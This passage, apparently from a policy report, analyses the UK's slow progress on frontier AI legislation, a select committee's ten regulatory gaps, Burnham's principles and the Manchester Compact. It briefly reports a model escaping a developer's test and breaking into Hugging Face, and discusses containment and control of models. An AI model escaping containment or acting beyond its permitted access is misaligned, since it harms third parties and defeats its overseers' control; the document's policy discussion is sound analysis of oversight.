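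The case for flexibility is stronger. DSIT warned in 2023 that detailed legislation would be hard to change as technology developed, and the EU's experience partly bears this out. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the technical standards companies needed were late, and the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the burden on companies was "heavier than expected". But the same amending law added the ban on nudification tools, which took effect less than five months after the EU adopted it. The UK plans no regulations on image generators until 2027.

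## Proposals for a UK law on the most capable models

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech later that month. According to Rough, the government had not introduced the legislation by October 2026.

### How the promised bill slipped

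The commitment in the King's Speech was weak from the start. Ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and none of the roughly 40 bills they listed for that session was about AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that he would legislate within a year. His bill would have made companies' testing agreements legally binding and turned AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

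Two months later, growth had become the main theme. On 29 January 2025, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about a "bold new AI blueprint" for the economy. He presented the government's work on safety as having put the country in a position to benefit from AI.

That February, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright. The original bill was short and mainly intended to make companies hand over their models to AISI for testing. Unnamed Labour sources gave the reason for the first delay, so the motive is less certain than the delay itself. Adding copyright cannot have helped the bill's progress, since ministers were already in a bitter dispute with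 musicians and writers over AI training.

The plan for compulsory testing lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as Prime Minister. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a hearing on 8 July, shortly before Andy Burnham replaced Starmer. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, cited a *Financial Times* report that Burnham's team was worried about a US-centred approach to AI.

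That might have suggested a change of policy, but the new government was slow to explain its policy. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Later that month Narayan told Byrne, who had evidently heard otherwise, that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation. He enclosed his article in *The Times*, which he said set out the government's approach.

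### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. Seven of the committee's eleven members are MPs from Labour, the governing party.

The committee held the first hearing of its new inquiry on 13 October and agreed the report just four weeks later, though it could also draw on evidence from an earlier inquiry into AI and work. It plans further reports.

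**Access and verification.** Pennyfield, the hypothetical London developer, is about to release a frontier model. The company has decided for itself how much help the model may give to someone making a dangerous virus, because the government has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. AISI can examine the model only if Pennyfield agrees. If Pennyfield announces that the model is safe, the law does not require an independent check.

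These three gaps are hard to close separately. An inspector with access but no threshold would learn what the model can do but not whether anyone had to act on it. If there were a threshold but no verification, Pennyfield would itself judge whether its model had reached it.

The committee argues that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide what level of risk is acceptable. Britain already does this for industrial hazards, where the Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. Engineers can estimate such a risk from decades of accidents and equipment failures. Nobody has comparable records for a model that might help with a biological weapon, so the first thresholds for AI would probably have to describe what a model can do instead of how likely it is to cause harm.

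**Internal use and release.** Pennyfield may use its model for months before releasing it to the public. The committee found too few controls on this internal use, on training and on containment (the measures that keep a model inside its test environment). A law that applied only from release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and would not cover the use of unreleased models to build their successors.

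The committee also found that developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. If the law required it, Pennyfield would have to show that it had dealt with the dangers, whereas now someone outside Pennyfield has to find them. No known method guarantees a model's behaviour, so a law that demanded proof of safety would ban every frontier model. Parliament would instead have to decide how much evidence is enough.

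The committee wants stronger safeguards where a release is irreversible, as it is when a developer publishes a model's weights.

No UK law requires frontier developers to report when a model escapes from a test. This would be among the easiest of the ten gaps to fill, because compulsory reporting does not require agreement on which models are too dangerous. The law would still need to define an incident narrowly enough not to overwhelm officials with reports of every broken instruction, but broadly enough to include near misses, which are the most useful for preventing serious damage.

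A power to restrict or halt deployment, which ministers now lack, would be more drastic. It would matter most in the few days between a bad test result and a planned launch, when there is no time for an ordinary investigation. The company would therefore need a quick way to appeal a mistaken order.

The committee considers the current arrangements for liability and redress inadequate. Even where existing law gives victims in Britain a claim, they may have to pursue a developer in California.

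Employment law already protects some whistleblowers, including workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing a danger to someone's health or safety. An engineer worried about Pennyfield's next model might qualify. But the UK has no frontier AI regulator for the engineer to approach, and much of what alarms staff at these companies is legal. A new law would help partly by making some of that conduct unlawful, though it would do little for an engineer working in San Francisco.

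The committee proposes a regulator separate from AISI. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes without assigning blame and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules. This separation encourages pilots and engineers to speak openly to investigators. The separation would be less complete for AI, because a new regulator would depend on AISI's tests until it had enough specialists of its own, and both would recruit from the same small group of people.

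The committee thought no single kind of law would be enough. It set out five approaches that might have to work together:

- targeted laws against known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights and remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic proposals. Employers have had a broad duty of this kind since 1974: they must protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable. A general duty can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed it, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But a developer cannot tell in advance exactly what it must do. Half a century of guidance and court decisions has clarified the duty for employers, while AI developers would start with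 almost none.

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a wider AI Bill. Byrne's committee focused mainly on frontier models, though its chapter on digital rights covers some of the same issues. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its reply is due in mid-January 2027.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover

The government has one relevant bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would also extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers, companies that run other organisations' computer systems. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face larger fines than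 they do now.

The bill places duties on organisations that someone might attack. It is not designed to regulate how a developer trains, tests or releases a model.

| Event | Who would have to report it under the bill? |
|---|---|
| Criminals use an AI agent to disable a hospital's computers | The hospital's operator, if the attack is serious enough |
| Someone attacks a British data centre where a developer runs its model | The data centre's operator, on the same condition |
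| Someone uses AI to attack a government department | Nobody, unless ministers later extend the rules to government services |
| A model escapes from a developer's test and breaks into an American software company | Probably nobody |
| A developer finds that its unreleased model can help make a biological weapon | Nobody |

Existing cyber rules cover the cloud services that some AI developers run, but those rules concern the security of the service rather than the harm a model might cause to other people.

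The bill's omission of government departments became awkward in November, when the Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyberattack. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. The Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment, but it would only commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. Burnham also ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

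The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in October that it would compare the bill's protections with the evidence it heard on safety testing and incident reporting. The bill could considerably help hospitals and water companies, but it would close none of the committee's ten gaps. It places the duty to report on the victim, who may not know which model was involved, while the developer, who holds the model's logs, has no duty to report.

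### Narayan's case against a bill for its own sake

Narayan's public statements in the autumn were not easy to reconcile. In late September, when asked about a warning from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, he replied that the risks had grown and that countries had to build defences because testing was not enough (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

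At the Labour conference he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he also claimed the UK had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. His reasons were that the country did not have the energy or data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

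John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material that it owns or has a licence to use. A developer that copies other material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but this does not amount to a ban. A shortage of data centres is not a legal restriction, and the government is trying to get more built.

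Copyright law also has little effect on training abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company, over the training of an image generator, but dropped that part of its claim after accepting there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. Even if Narayan were right about British law, people in Britain could still use, or be harmed by, a model trained abroad.

On 12 October Narayan was more open to new laws. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said at Imperial College London, and he promised to use every power the government had. He added that the government would not look to law alone, and spoke of scientific expertise and the ability to respond when things go wrong. He did not say what would make a frontier AI law necessary. The same afternoon, AISI published an initial list of areas for technical standards.

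### Burnham's four principles and the Manchester Compact

Burnham went further in evidence to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, calling for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives Burnham's four principles in a transcript published that evening. People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. Finally, AI should be a force for good, which he said meant concentrating the models in the hands of good actors.

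Byrne told Burnham that these echoed much of his committee's report. The overlap is real but incomplete.

| Gap identified by the committee | Closest of Burnham's principles |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable risk | None |
| No statutory access to models | Independent checks, though he did not propose a legal power |
| No independent verification | Independent checks |
| Too few controls on internal use, training and containment | Human control |
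| No evidence of safety required before release | Independent checks, in part |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Openness about risks |
| No power to halt deployment | Human control, though he did not say who could intervene |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Keeping models from bad actors |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None |

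Burnham told the committee that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers, and some of the increase could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. The reported increase is a good reason to strengthen defences now, but a weaker one for pre-release testing, because the attackers may have used models that anyone can download.

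He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Shehab Khan, a political journalist, objected in a video commentary the next day that "principles are not laws". *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) pointed out that Burnham had not confirmed any new legislation.

Burnham prefers to agree international principles before passing a British law. There is a decent argument for that order, since a model can do damage in any country where people can reach it, and developers would find one set of rules easier to follow than twenty. If the UK legislated first, it might also have to rewrite its law to match whatever the G20 agreed.

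But an international agreement would not replace a British law. The G20 cannot bind its members, let alone companies. Byrne's committee wants a full convention and has asked for evidence on how the UK could secure one in 2027. A convention would bind the states that joined it, but Parliament would still have to pass legislation before a British regulator could enforce its terms against Pennyfield. Negotiating first therefore only postpones the decision about a UK law.

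G20 leaders usually meet towards the end of the presidency year, so a bill that waited for the Manchester Compact would probably not begin until 2028, and the next general election is due by August 2029. Ministers could shorten the wait by introducing the less contentious parts now, such as incident reporting, which Burnham already supports in principle.

### Reach over American and Chinese developers

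One objection to a British law is that most leading developers are American or Chinese. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead, but needs the support of both the United States and China.

This objection applies to some of the ten gaps much more than to others. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in the UK, wherever the company is based, as it did for foreign websites in the Online Safety Act and as the EU has done for general-purpose models. It could require companies to provide evidence of testing before a UK launch and to report incidents that affect people in the UK. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a court would have a local office to which it could direct orders.

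British law has far less power over what a company does with an unreleased model in California. A British regulator could ask about it as a condition of a later launch in the UK, but it could not easily inspect the laboratory or stop a training run. A purely British law would therefore do least about the danger that most worries AISI's directors, and Burnham is right to look abroad for ways to address it.

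A company could also respond to a strict law by leaving the UK out of a launch. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, has given this as a reason not to legislate alone. British customers would lose the model, yet criminals abroad could still use it against British targets. The threat is more believable if the UK demands something no other country does. A company that has already documented and tested its model for the EU would save little by refusing to show the same evidence in the UK.

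### Trust between AISI and the developers

AISI has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that a new law must protect it. A developer that feared a fine might send every question through its lawyers and give testers only what the law required.

Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would reduce this risk, provided the law also set out when AISI had to pass on its findings. A developer could reasonably accept AISI reporting a model that crossed a dangerous threshold, as long as AISI did not report every flaw it was working with the developer to fix.

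Developers may be less opposed to rules than this argument assumes. Burnham said that people in the industry, including some at leading companies, had told him that intervention was needed. But telling a Prime Minister this commits them to little, and a company may welcome global guardrails while resisting a particular British duty.

Onwurah's letter to Narayan raised the case of Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI action plan. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest. The case is not evidence that anyone has influenced AISI's tests, but a regulator with published rules and a duty to explain its decisions would give the public more to rely on than good relations between officials and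 companies.

### The cost to growth

The committee argues that safety rules would help the economy. It cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that AI could raise UK labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. The committee calculates from these estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

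Both figures use the top of the range. At the bottom, the same method gives about £12 billion a year, and an economy about £120 billion larger after ten years. Both estimates measure the benefit of AI rather than the cost of a law. If compulsory testing delayed all of those gains by a month, annual output would be about £3 billion lower on the higher estimate, or roughly 0.1% of the economy. The true cost of a month's testing should be much smaller, because businesses could keep using the models they already had. The cost would be larger if developers stopped offering their best models in the UK.

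Against this, the committee argues that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. Narayan made a similar point to the Business and Trade Committee in February, before Burnham took office, saying the country would capture the opportunity only if people adopted AI with trust. That is plausible for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool but less obvious for the public, since most adults in Ofcom's survey already used chatbots without any frontier AI law. A better economic argument for legislation is that a serious accident could set back adoption for years, and a modest testing duty would be worth its much smaller cost if it made an accident less likely.

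### Models that anyone can download

Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which the committee describes as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Many are also cheap. A British law could cover a company that offered one as a service in the UK, but it could not make a developer in Hangzhou withdraw weights that were already on people's computers. Narayan concluded that open models make it "impossible to be an isolated island".

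Critics can fairly object that a frontier law would mostly burden the companies that already let AISI test their models, while an attacker could choose a model from a developer that does not. The law could still help, because open-weight models trail closed ones by some months on AISI's cyber tasks. If a regulator learned early what a closed model could do, hospitals and banks would have those months to fix their systems before a similar ability became freely available.

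They would have to use them, though, so Narayan is right to emphasise defences. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Budget added £500 million for model testing, for cyber defences that use AI, and for making schools, hospitals and councils more secure. Spending on defences helps no matter which country the attacker's model comes from. It is not a substitute for testing, because defenders need to know what to prepare for, and patching software faster is little help against a biological weapon.

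### What Ofcom's experience suggests

The Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator new powers over technology companies, many of them foreign, is the UK's closest precedent for such a law, and the experience supports the argument for acting early. In a Commons debate in December 2025, published by Westminster Brief, an MP who had worked at Ofcom said that Britain had held off regulating the internet to support innovation, but that large companies had still taken over much of it and it lacked the diversity and safety people might want.

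That is a fair warning about waiting to regulate, but it is less certain that the delay made these companies dominant. They also grew dominant in countries with quite different rules, and heavy regulation can favour large firms because they can afford the lawyers.

Ofcom's trouble collecting fines from obscure overseas sites is a limited argument against a frontier regulator, because there are only a few frontier developers, they are well known, and they want British customers. X is a closer comparison than those sites, and it changed Grok within days of Ofcom opening an investigation.

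The delays are a better reason for caution. Ofcom needed long consultations before most of the Act's duties could begin, and its investigation of X has still not produced a decision. At that pace, a regulator would be judging models that developers had already replaced. The same former Ofcom employee told MPs that state enforcement would have to change for automated tools, because it currently depends on being able to audit the people providing a service.

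Parliament could avoid some of the delay by putting a few clear duties in the Act that apply without a code, such as giving access to a model before release and reporting serious incidents. More detailed standards could follow. Even a year's wait would be long for this technology. In 2026 OpenAI took less than five months to go from a model that failed every attempt at AISI's hardest cyber test to one that succeeded on every attempt.
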